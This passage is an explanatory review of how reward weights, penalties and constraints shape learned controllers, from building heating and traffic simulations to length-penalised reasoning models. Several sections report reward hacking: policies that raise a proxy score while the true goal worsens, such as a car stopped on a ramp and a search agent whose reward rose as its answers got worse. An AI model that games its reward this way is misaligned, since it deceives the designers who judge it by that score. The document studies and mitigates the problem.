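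On the invented winter day from the first section, the three efficient policies have 12, 5 and 1 degree-hours of discomfort. The best choice switches from the first to the second at an exchange rate of 0.57 kWh per degree-hour, and from the second to the third at 1.5. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero, the step size is 0.04 and training finds the best policy every time.

| Budget (degree-hours) | Multiplier (kWh per degree-hour) | Resulting policy |
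|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 0.28, 0.56, 0.84, then constant | Heating morning and evening |
| 3 | Rises to 1.52, then alternates between 1.44 and 1.52 | Alternates between heating all day and heating morning and evening |
| 0 | Rises without end | Heating all day, still 1 degree-hour over budget |

With a discomfort budget of 3, no single policy uses exactly the whole budget. The algorithm alternates between a policy that exceeds it and one that stays below it, so discomfort is 3 only on average. Liebeskind and colleagues also constrain an average, the expected discounted discomfort over all training episodes, so mild evenings in some episodes can offset a cold one in another.

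### A multiplier that never settled

Liebeskind and colleagues set the budget to zero because they wanted the house to stay within its bounds at every step. Discomfort cannot be negative, so with this budget the multiplier can rise but never fall. It would stop rising only if expected discomfort reached zero. That is impossible because an episode can begin with the house too cold, and no controller can warm it instantly. An episode can also begin with the house too warm, and it has no cooling. The last row of the table above shows the same situation.

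The researchers had capped the multiplier at 100, and it reached the cap in all ten runs, five with each learning algorithm, while the estimated discomfort was still above zero. Because they had chosen the cap, it became a hand-set weight, 50 times the largest one in their sweep, and a different cap could have produced a different controller. At that weight, a controller would use 400 kWh, almost a fortnight's electricity, to avoid one kelvin-hour of discomfort (one degree for one hour).

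The MPC has no multiplier that changes during training. For its hard-constrained version, the researchers set the weight on discomfort to 1,000, above the threshold for an exact penalty. The table compares the hard-constrained versions with the weighted ones and with the conventional controller supplied with the simulation. The middle column gives the whole house's electricity use over a fortnight.

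| Controller | Electricity (kWh/m²) | Electricity (kWh) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 480 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 415 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 405 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 409 | 14.3 |
| MPC, hard constraint | 2.30 | 442 | 4.3 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 2.81 | 540 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, Lagrangian | 2.76 | 530 | 12.7 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 595 | 3.8 |
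| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 543 | 5.2 |

The hard-constrained versions of the MPC, SAC and DDPG use 7, 33 and 30 per cent more electricity, respectively, than the versions with a weight of 2. The extra electricity amounts to 13, 25 and 75 kWh for each further kelvin-hour avoided, about a hundred times as much as in the range where the weight has most effect. The DDPG figure is very uncertain because it comes from dividing by a difference of 1.6 kelvin-hours, and repeated runs differ by about 6.

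Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm does. Each of the three methods gives almost the same combination of energy and discomfort at some weight. At a weight of 2, their electricity use is within 2 per cent of one another, but SAC and DDPG leave about twice as much discomfort as the MPC. If each kelvin-hour of discomfort is counted as 8 kWh, SAC's extra discomfort is equivalent to 53 kWh, about an eighth of the electricity it uses.

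The choice of algorithm matters much more once the constraint replaces the weight. Both Lagrangian controllers use at least 20 per cent more electricity than the hard-constrained MPC and leave more discomfort. They also do worse on both measures than the MPC with a weight of 2, so a controller can keep the house warmer than they do with less electricity. Part of the gap may arise because the MPC, unlike the learned controllers, estimates the temperatures of the floor and walls and receives an exact forecast of the heat from people and appliances.

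The Lagrangian SAC controller's training also fell short. At a weight of 100, its total penalty for electricity and discomfort is equivalent to about 3,500 kWh, compared with about 2,100 kWh for ordinary SAC trained at that weight from the start. The Lagrangian controller spent only part of its training at the final weight, because the multiplier had to rise to it first. The search for training settings may also have contributed. For the Lagrangian versions, it favoured settings that used the least electricity, provided discomfort did not exceed that of the conventional controller, which allowed far more discomfort than the zero budget did.

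### A budget for discomfort

A budget above zero would let the multiplier fall as well as rise, so it could settle at a finite value. The budget would have to exceed the discomfort no controller can avoid. For the Brussels house, the 4.3 kelvin-hours left by the hard-constrained MPC roughly indicate that minimum. Liebeskind and colleagues stress that a positive budget is a different specification, since it limits total discomfort and no longer requires the house to stay within its bounds at every step.

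A discomfort budget may be closer to what some users want. In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones (2026) let the user of an MPC set an average discomfort per step. At each step, the controller adds the budgeted amount to a running account and subtracts the discomfort that occurred. If the account has a surplus, the controller widens the temperature bounds, up to a limit, to save energy. If the account is overdrawn, it makes the bounds slightly narrower than the user asked for.

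With a discomfort budget of 0.005 kelvin-hours per step, the controller used 31.9 per cent less energy than the default controller in a simulated one-zone building and caused 36.2 per cent less discomfort. Over a fortnight of 15-minute steps, this budget adds up to 6.7 kelvin-hours, about the same discomfort as under the Brussels MPC at a weight of 2. Shi and Jones also ran three six-day tests in an occupied home, where average discomfort stayed close to or below the budget.

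These savings are measured against the default controller, so they do not show that a budget works better than a weight. Shi and Jones cite a study in which a controller with a well-tuned weight reduced energy costs by 17 to 34 per cent and discomfort by 30 to 95 per cent compared with a rule-based controller. The main advantage of a budget is that a resident can choose an amount of discomfort before the heating season without knowing what weight would produce it.

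Even with a budget, the designer still sets by hand how strongly the bounds respond to the account, how far they may widen or narrow, and a weight on predicted violations for when the house cannot meet even the adjusted bounds. Because the budget limits only average discomfort, it also allows the discomfort to come all at once. The 6.7 kelvin-hours could be a barely noticeable shortfall spread over two weeks, or one evening when the house is more than two degrees too cold for three hours.

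### Constraints where the controller can meet them

A hard constraint is most useful when one controller must run many buildings, because the weight needed to enforce a comfort requirement differs between them. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, tested this on a competition in which one controller must run commercial buildings that are new to it. The competition's score weights comfort at 0.6, and energy cost and carbon emissions at 0.2 each.

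The table compares two versions of an MPC with the same building model and solver. In one version, the predicted temperature of every zone must stay within its comfort band. If no action achieves this, the controller first minimises the violation and then the cost. The other version adds a weighted penalty for each degree outside the band. Scores are in thousandths, and lower is better.

| Treatment of comfort | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
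|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Comfort weight 100,000 W per degree and zone | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Comfort weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Comfort weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Comfort weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

As with the cart's absolute penalty, a large enough weight gives the same result as the hard constraint. A weight of 10,000 is large enough on the training scenarios, where it scores slightly better than the constraint. A designer who tuned the weight on those scenarios would choose it, and would then do 3.9 per cent worse than the hard constraint on the unseen buildings. The loss varies with climate, from 11.6 per cent in Phoenix and 4.9 per cent in Minneapolis to none in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. A weight is safe only if it is above the highest threshold among the buildings, and it then behaves like the hard constraint.

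The loss may be smaller on other sets of buildings. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the controller with a weight of 10,000 scored 0.01184 and the hard-constrained one scored 0.01185. Only 6 of the 48 unseen buildings scored more than 1 per cent worse with the weight, so the average loss comes from a minority of them.

Designers can also try to make one weight suit many buildings. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark with thousands of simulated buildings, divides energy use and temperature error by scaling constants so that the two terms are similar in size in every building. Sinergym offers a reward that estimates the scaling from a moving average during the simulation. According to its documentation, this is less accurate at first, so the exchange rate between energy and temperature error presumably drifts until the averages settle. Thresholds can still differ between buildings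 even when the terms are similar in size, because a threshold depends on how much energy it takes to remove the last of the discomfort.

A penalty works better than a constraint when full comfort is worth less than the energy it requires. Chen and colleagues estimated from the training scenarios that removing the last of the discomfort would be worthwhile only if comfort had a weight of at least 0.15 in the score. The actual weight was 0.6, about four times as high, which favours the constraint. When they rescored the same runs with lower comfort weights, a penalty scored 1.8 per cent better than the hard constraint at a weight of 0.06 and 28 per cent better at 0.006.

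A hard constraint on comfort also requires a model that predicts the temperature each action will produce, because the controller chooses airflow and heating, not the temperature itself. Some requirements are simpler to enforce. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a design that enforces indoor air quality outside the learned policy, which removes one weight from the reward and guarantees enough ventilation whatever the policy has learned.

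Chen and colleagues tested three ways to include the comfort requirement in reinforcement learning. The first used the competition's fixed weights as the reward. The second used Lagrangian training with a small positive budget. The third used *projection*, which uses a building model to replace any action that would break the comfort band with the nearest action that would not.

The policy trained with fixed weights never learned to meet the requirement. Poor training is the likely cause, because the MPC results show that the comfort weight was high enough to make comfort worth the electricity it requires. The projected policy met the requirement from the start and gave the best results early on. With longer training, it got worse and the Lagrangian policy overtook it. Each method had only two runs at the longest training length, tested on the first week of four scenarios, so the ranking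 could change with more runs.

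## Traffic and game agents trained with the wrong weights

A weight sweep shows what each weight produces, but measuring the harm done by a wrong weight requires two reward formulas. The controller trains on a *proxy reward*, while a *true reward*, which is not used in training, measures what the designer wanted. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine such pairs in four simulations and checked whether a policy that scored better on the proxy also scored better on the true reward.

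In the traffic simulation, the policy drives some of the cars and a model of human drivers controls the rest. In the epidemic simulation, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules. The policy also plays Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river, and gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

Each proxy has one of three faults. *Misweighting* means the proxy has the right terms in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty on acceleration relative to commuting time. A proxy can also use the wrong measure of a goal, such as average speed instead of commuting time, which Pan and colleagues call an ontological misspecification. Finally, a proxy can have too narrow a scope, as when a city measures speeds only on its motorways and so pushes congestion into side streets.

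### Four misweighted rewards

In four of the nine cases the only fault was a weight that was too low.

| Simulation | Term with too low a weight | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration | No |
| Traffic at a bottleneck | Lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Harm to health | No |
| Riverraid | Jerky movement | No in the summary table, yes in the text |

The text and the summary table probably differ on Riverraid because they describe different tests. The true reward favours staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy penalises jerky movement too little. In the text, both rewards rose together at first, and further training on the proxy then lowered the true reward. The table seems to show what happened as the policy's neural network grew, and a larger network need not have the same effect as longer training. A reader who relies on the table alone would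 count one harmful misweighting out of four, when there were at least two.

For a separate exercise, one of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic, including 7 of the 10 policies in what appears to be the acceleration case as problematic. But Pan and colleagues based the labels on how each policy's true reward compared with that of the other policies, so a policy can be labelled problematic even if the true reward did not fall as the networks grew.

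The low weight on acceleration did little damage because the proxy and true rewards were highly correlated, so policies that did well on one generally did well on the other. The correlation at the bottleneck was also positive, but training on the proxy still lowered the true reward there.

Pan and colleagues do not print the coefficients of the four misweighted rewards, so a designer cannot tell from the paper how far off the relative weights were in each. Three cases in the summary table show no fall. The policies in those cases might tolerate wrong weights, or the weights might have been only slightly wrong, or wrong in a range where they have little effect, like the higher discomfort weights in the Brussels house.

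### The car that stops on the ramp

Four of the other five proxies lowered the true reward; the exception was a second fault in Riverraid. In the best-known case, a car joins a motorway from a ramp. The proxy rewards a high average speed, while the true reward favours a short average commute. Policies with small networks merge the car, but those with larger networks stop it on the ramp because merging would slow the more numerous cars already on the motorway.

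An invented example shows how a reward for average speed can favour stopping a car on the ramp. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all eleven travel at 20 metres per second and cover the next kilometre in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other ten travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, and the average speed over all eleven cars, counting the stopped one as zero, rises to 22.7. But once the stopped car's journey takes longer than 150 seconds, the average commute is worse than if it had merged, and at ten minutes the average is 91 seconds. The average commute keeps growing while the car waits, but its effect on the average speed stays the same because it still counts as a single zero.

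Changing the weight on speed would not help, since a higher weight makes stopping more attractive and a much lower one removes the reason to keep traffic moving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a version of this task in which the proxy and true rewards have the same weights. The rewards differ only in their first term, which measures speed in the proxy and commuting time in the true reward. In both rewards, this term and acceleration each have a weight of 1, and the gap between cars has a weight of 0.1.

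The epidemic case is closer to misweighting, because a missing term amounts to a weight of zero. In Liu and colleagues' version, the proxy gives infections a weight of 10, the strictness of the rules 0.1 and abrupt changes 0.01. The true reward adds a political cost, also with a weight of 10, so the proxy leaves out a term that counts as much as its largest. No adjustment of the other three weights brings it back, and a weight sweep would never reveal that it was missing. (Language models that write rewards also leave out terms, as a later section describes.)

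In the insulin simulation, the proxy measures the patient's risk from badly controlled blood sugar, and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment to the patient. Pan and colleagues use market prices of \$1,350 for an emergency visit for low blood sugar and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall at these prices.

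Whether that counts as harm depends on who defines the true reward. Liu and colleagues reverse the original setup by training on the patient's cost and evaluating the result on blood sugar. A patient who cannot afford insulin and a doctor judging only health could disagree about which of the two policies had gone wrong.

### Larger networks, longer training, finer actions

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward. In the five harmful cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of them it dropped sharply at some size as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call these sudden changes *phase transitions*. The ramp is the clearest example because the car either merges or doesn't.

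They also tested three other ways of making a controller more capable. The first was longer training, which produced the Riverraid result above. The second was finer actions. They rounded the traffic policy's outputs to multiples of a fixed step, and as they made the step smaller, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. The third was better information. In the epidemic simulation, more testing of the population gave the policy better information about infections, and it achieved a similar proxy reward but a slightly lower true reward.

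Finer actions left the training reward unchanged, so a designer who watched only that score would wrongly conclude that the upgrade had made no difference. Small experiments are also an unreliable guide, because a fault in the reward that does no harm with a small network can do harm with a larger one. The usual remedy for an under-trained controller is to train it harder. That would have helped the robots that stood still and the rig that oscillated, because training had not found the best policy for their reward. But a controller with a faulty reward may perform acceptably only because training has not found the best policy for that reward either, so further training could make it worse.

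Checking a few policies for correlation between proxy and true reward gives little protection. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation over 30 runs for two policies in each case, one less than 1 per cent of the way through training and the other with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the second policy but usually still high. It was negative only in the on-ramp task with the wrong measure, although several other cases also ended with a lower true reward.

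They also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compare an unknown policy's actions with those of a small network that people have already judged acceptable, and score the policy higher the more its actions differ. The table shows how often one detector, which averages the difference over all steps, scored a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one, which random guessing would do half the time.

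| Fault | Correct comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting, on-ramp | 17 of 21 | 81.0% |
| Misweighting, bottleneck | 24 of 27 | 88.9% |
| Narrow scope, on-ramp | 47 of 63 | 74.6% |
| Wrong measure, on-ramp | 59 of 112 | 52.7% |
| Missing political cost, epidemic | 19 of 42 | 45.2% |

This detector worked fairly well on the problematic misweighted policies but was no better than guessing on policies trained with wrong measures. A detector that used the range of the differences instead of their average reached 88.1 per cent on the epidemic case, perhaps because those policies acted unusually at only a few moments. Each case had between 10 and 23 policies, so the percentages are rough.

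### Why a better proxy score can lower the true reward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the rise and fall geometrically. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The winter day from the first section can illustrate the argument with two terms.

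Suppose the right exchange rate is 1 kWh per degree-hour, but the designer sets the energy weight at half its proper value, so the controller trains at a rate of 2. It starts out heating at poorly chosen hours, and training moves it in whichever direction lowers its training penalty fastest. That direction removes 2 degree-hours of discomfort for every kilowatt-hour it saves. Because discomfort and energy use both fall, the true penalty falls too.

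This continues until the controller reaches the frontier, at 13.4 kWh and 2.75 degree-hours. (A controller can achieve these averages by heating all day on 56 per cent of days, chosen at random, and only in the morning and evening on the rest.) From there, it can lower one quantity only by raising the other. Under the wrong weights, more heating increases the reward, so the controller ends up heating all day.

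| Stage | Electricity (kWh) | Discomfort (degree-hours) | Proxy penalty (rate 2) | True penalty (rate 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, ill-chosen hours | 15 | 6 | 27 | 21 |
| Reaching the frontier | 13.4 | 2.75 | 18.9 | 16.1 |
| End, heating all day | 16 | 1 | 18 | 17 |
| Best policy for the right weights | 10 | 5 | 20 | 15 |

The proxy penalty falls throughout, while the true penalty falls by 4.9 and then rises by 0.9. Most of the benefit comes early, when the controller is wasting electricity and any sensible weights would favour the same changes. The weights start to matter when the controller can improve one term of the penalty only by making another worse.

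Each reward can be drawn as an arrow pointing in the direction in which it improves fastest. If one kilowatt-hour and one degree-hour are drawn at the same length, the arrows for the correct rate of 1 and the mistaken rate of 2 are 18.4 degrees apart. Any rate between 0.57 and 1.5 would have done no lasting harm, because training then moves the controller in the opposite direction, to the best policy. Even a rate of 1.4, which is 40 per cent too high, gives that result. Just above 1.5, where the arrow is about 11 degrees from the correct one, the controller ends up heating all day.

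The angle in this drawing depends on the units, so measuring electricity in watt-hours would change it. Karwowski and colleagues instead describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. The possible lists of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and every reward is an arrow in the same space. Once they remove any part of the rewards that cannot affect the ranking of policies, an angle of zero between two rewards means that both rank all policies identically.

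If training starts inside the solid and the angle between the two arrows is below 90 degrees, the true reward always rises until the path first meets a face. The path turns at each new face, and the true reward may fall after any turn. The proxy reward also rises more slowly per unit of distance after each turn, so the angle between the path and the proxy's arrow grows. The true reward is therefore more likely to fall the longer training goes on, and less likely to fall the smaller the angle between the two arrows.

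Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such falls in true reward are in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They drew pairs of rewards at random, blended each pair into a series of ten proxies at different distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Engineers do not choose rewards at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the same thing will happen with a hand-tuned controller. The worlds were also small enough to solve without a neural network. Still, the same mechanism could produce Pan and colleagues' results if larger networks and longer training both optimise the proxy more strongly.

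### Stopping early, and its price

A designer who cannot correct the reward can stop training before the true reward might fall. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs one extra number, θ, the largest angle the designer believes could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{length of the proxy's arrow}.$$

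If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's arrow, the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance is the arrow's length times cos φ. The true reward's arrow may lie up to θ further away from the step, so the step can lower the true reward once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently, once cos φ is less than sin θ.

In the heating example, the proxy's arrow has a length of √5, or 2.24, and θ is 18.4 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. Training continues on the way to the frontier, where the gain is 2.24 per unit of distance, but stops at the frontier because the gain along it is only 0.28. The true penalty is then 16.1 instead of 17. Continuing would be safe only if θ were below 7.1 degrees. In that case the right exchange rate would have to be above 1.5, the point at which heating all day becomes the best policy anyway.

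Stopping did not correct the weights, and correcting them would have brought the penalty down to 15. If the rate of 2 had been right, stopping would have left the penalty at 18.9 when it could have been 18. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward but gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

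The rule also depends on a good estimate of θ. If the designer sets θ too low, the policy may in the worst case do as much harm as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by having experts judge the true reward directly, but a designer with access to such judgements could also use them to adjust the weights. Early stopping makes most sense where a mediocre policy would be safe but a fall in the true reward would be dangerous.

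### Retests from 2025 and 2026

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, later confirmed the harm from wrong measures by training policies in versions of the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks. The controlled cars again blocked the ramp when rewarded for average speed. Without a political cost in its reward, the epidemic policy kept strict rules in force even when infections were low. When the proxy was the cost of insulin treatment, the policy saved money at the expense of the patient's health.

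They then repaired the proxies by learning a correction from preferences between runs of the current policy and runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. These preferences are used to find where the proxy gives too much reward. The correction mostly lowers the reward for behaviour in the run that wasn't preferred, and leaves the proxy alone where it already ranked the two runs correctly. The repaired rewards produced policies that outperformed the reference policy in every task. But the preferences were simulated using the true reward, and real people would be slower and less consistent.

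Training for longer on the repaired reward gave the same or better results in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but it eventually made the policy worse in the insulin task, as it did in Riverraid.

Liu and colleagues instead train a policy to do well under the worst plausible true reward. The designer chooses a correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward, measured on the behaviour of a reference policy. The worst case is the proxy reward minus a penalty for behaving differently from the reference policy. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy reward is $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, so choosing a lower $r$, which means trusting the proxy less, keeps the policy closer to the reference. The weight is about 0.5 at the correlation of 0.9 they chose for the insulin task and 3.2 at the 0.3 they chose for traffic.

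One version of the method assumes that the designer knows the right reward terms but not their weights, as in misweighting. It performed best when only those weights could vary in the worst case. When Liu and colleagues scored it on terms absent from training, its performance fell, while the version without that assumption lost very little. Hedging against wrong weights therefore gave limited protection against a missing term.

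The main experiments in both papers use rewards with wrong measures or missing terms. Neither paper repeats the four misweighted cases or varies the size of the network, so the evidence that a wrong weight alone can cause a sudden drop still comes mainly from one bottleneck in one traffic simulator.

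## Language models charged for the length of their answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Each *token* it writes, often a word or part of one, takes computing time. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) reports that an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek filled more than a page when asked for the sum of 1 and 1. Long answers keep users waiting and use more electricity, and the paper points out that even a large company may lose money by serving them. Developers therefore often add a length penalty to the reward. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that DeepSeek did so for its later model V3.2.

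The simplest version is the familiar two-term reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − (length weight × tokens used)

For language models, tokens take the place of energy, and a wrong answer takes the place of terminal error. If the model can also search the web or run programs, developers may penalise each of these *tool calls* as they penalise tokens.

### When a long attempt is worth its tokens

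Suppose a short answer to a hard question is always wrong, but 10,000 more tokens raise the chance of success from 0 to 0.3. The long attempt adds 0.3 to the expected reward for correctness, so it is worthwhile only if the length weight is below 0.00003 per token. At a weight of 0.00002, the extra tokens subtract 0.2, and the best policy is to make the long attempt. At 0.00005 they subtract 0.5, and the best policy is to give a quick wrong answer.

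A correct answer offsets the penalty for 50,000 tokens at the lower weight and 20,000 at the higher one. The hard question needs about 33,000 tokens per expected correct answer, so attempting it increases the expected reward only at the lower weight. An easy question is worth attempting at either weight. If 500 tokens raise the chance of success from 0 to 0.95, the penalty at the higher weight is only 0.025. A model trained at the higher weight will therefore keep solving easy questions and stop attempting hard ones. Like the Brussels heat pump that stayed off at low discomfort weights, it has found the best policy for its reward.

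*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives the general rule that, at the length that maximises reward, one more token raises the chance of a correct answer by the length weight. Any positive weight therefore stops the reasoning before accuracy has levelled off, as the cart stopped short of its target. The paper proposes rewarding length at first and penalising it only once accuracy has stabilised, much as the robot designers phased in their penalties. However, no schedule can make up for a final weight that is too high.

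### Weight sweeps on easy and hard questions

Arora and Zanette trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 3,200 maths problems, using length-penalty weights of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. They penalised length only in correct answers, and compared each one's length with that of other correct answers to the same question. A 9,000-token answer to a hard problem therefore loses no more reward than a 300-token answer to an easy one, if both are of typical length for their problem.

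Compared with a weight of zero, a weight of 0.2 cut the model's token use by 77 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but by only 22 per cent on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition. On MATH500, which lies between them in difficulty, a weight of 0.1 shortened the larger model's answers from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens and reduced accuracy by 1 per cent. A weight of 0.4 reduced accuracy further, which Arora and Zanette attribute to answers shrinking faster than the model could adapt. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different penalty. A weight of 1 shortened answers greatly but left accuracy little better than the original model's, while a weight of 0.33 kept most of the improvement.

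A fixed penalty per token is the same for easy and hard questions. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared training with a fixed penalty, with no penalty, and with their own design, which reduces the penalty on hard questions. The table shows accuracy and average tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the easiest test first.

| Test | No length penalty | Fixed penalty per token | Penalty reduced on hard questions |
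|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.1%, 1,921 tokens | 76.1%, 421 tokens | 85.0%, 1,211 tokens |
| MATH500 | 86.1%, 4,166 tokens | 84.3%, 3,069 tokens | 86.2%, 3,248 tokens |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1%, 6,953 tokens | 74.5%, 5,336 tokens | 76.3%, 5,556 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0%, 11,202 tokens | 23.3%, 10,160 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |

The fixed penalty lowered accuracy the most on the easiest test, the opposite of what the worked example predicts. The drop on AIME is about 8 of 480 attempts, so it could be due to chance.

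The training algorithm may explain the result on GSM8K. To normalise the rewards within a group of answers, GRPO subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Arora and Zanette work out what happens when every answer in the group is correct. If the length penalty spreads the rewards evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, where α is the length weight, their average is $1-\alpha/2$ and their standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$. The shortest answer then gets a normalised score of

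$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3},$$

whatever the value of α. On questions that the model always gets right, even a tiny length weight therefore pushes towards shorter answers at full strength. Accuracy dropped sharply when Arora and Zanette tried this normalisation, so they left it out of their main runs. Peng and colleagues used GRPO for the fixed penalty, but an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation for the runs without a penalty. Their comparison therefore changes two things at once.

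Other results fit the worked example better. Liu and colleagues gave a model with 4 billion parameters one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. After training with GRPO, accuracy fell only from 94.6 to 93.9 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, but from 63.7 to 54.6 per cent on AIME 2024. The share of AIME answers longer than 4,000 tokens fell from 71 to 2.5 per cent.

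However, shortening answers may barely reduce accuracy on the hardest questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) examined three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and found that accuracy depended on length mainly for questions the model solved in 25 to 75 per cent of attempts, with little difference on easier or harder ones.

### Charging only for correct answers

If the length penalty applies to every answer, a short wrong answer gets a higher reward than a long wrong one, which favours giving up. Applying the penalty only to correct answers removes this advantage. In the worked example, with a weight of 0.00005, the long attempt then has an expected reward of 0.3 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.15, while giving up gets a reward of zero.

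The model may still give up accuracy for a shorter answer when the shorter attempt has some chance of success. Suppose a 1,000-token attempt has a 0.2 chance of success and earns 0.95 if it succeeds, while an 11,000-token attempt has a 0.3 chance and earns 0.45. The expected rewards are 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 and 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135, so the best policy is to make the short attempt, although it succeeds a third less often.

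Peng and colleagues therefore multiply the length penalty by the share of attempts at the question that were correct, so harder questions carry a weaker penalty. They also compare the length of a correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers. Averaged over the four tests, the model trained this way used 19 per cent fewer tokens than one trained without a penalty and was 0.4 percentage points more accurate. Without the adjustment for difficulty, AIME accuracy was 21.9 per cent instead of 26.5.

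The design still has a weight to tune, and when Peng and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 0.5, AIME accuracy fell from 24.9 to 23.1 per cent. Even the best accuracy in this sweep is below the 26.5 per cent in the main results, so differences between runs or settings seem to matter about as much as the weight.

Liu and colleagues tested a simpler change on a 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the 4,000-token budget but gave the model the point for meeting it only if its answer was also correct. The runs below use GDPO, their variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately before adding them.

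| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH answers over budget | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.6% | 26.0% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Length point for any answer | 93.9% | 0.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length point for correct answers only | 93.9% | 1.4% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The change raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points and kept almost nine in ten answers within the budget. However, the reward no longer penalises length in failed attempts, so a model could write at great length on questions it will never solve, while the developer still pays for every token.

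More elaborate budgets do not always help. *The Halt Vector* (2026) calculates that a single token limit would give no useful training signal on about 52 per cent of 3,000 problems, compared with 1 per cent for limits based on each problem's correct answers. But in training, a simple penalty applied to all problems did better than every version with individual limits. The simple penalty reduced token use by only 5.9 per cent on a competition test and lowered accuracy from 81.3 to 80.3 per cent.

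### A search agent that scored better and answered worse

Tool-call penalties can also discourage effort where a task needs it most. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), applying the same brevity requirements to every task taught an agent to explore too little on tasks that needed several linked tool calls. *SAAS* (2026) penalises searches only when the answer is fully correct and, if the question requires searching, only those beyond the minimum needed. But removing the tool-call penalty altogether led to more searches and fewer correct answers in *Search-G1* (2026).

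Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose reward rose as its answers got worse. The book reports Verma's own training runs. A model with 4 billion parameters answered factual questions by searching Wikipedia, and its reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

- *Correctness*: a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer matches the reference answer.
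- *Grounding*: a reward for answers whose words appear in the retrieved passages.
- *Cost*: a penalty on the number of tool calls.
- *Redundancy*: a penalty on repeated or similar searches.
- *Validity*: a penalty on malformed tool calls.

After 500 training steps, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference for about 26.8 per cent of test questions. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88 per cent, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9 per cent. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the limit on answer length, suspecting that it was cutting answers off, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

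At step 1,000 the agent was making about one search per question. This keeps the cost penalty low and leaves no earlier search to repeat, and a phrase copied from a retrieved passage counts as grounded even if it is the wrong answer. But some test questions require two facts from separate searches. Verma had earlier gained about 15 percentage points on such questions just by allowing the agent four turns. (Elsewhere the book says that the agent learned to search a lot, which does not fit the single search in its timeline.)

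To remedy this, Verma multiplied the four other terms by a factor that depends on the correctness score. The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect score. A completely wrong answer therefore earns no reward for looking well researched. Verma reports that this stopped the agent from raising its reward by getting worse, and that a run without the factor performed less well.

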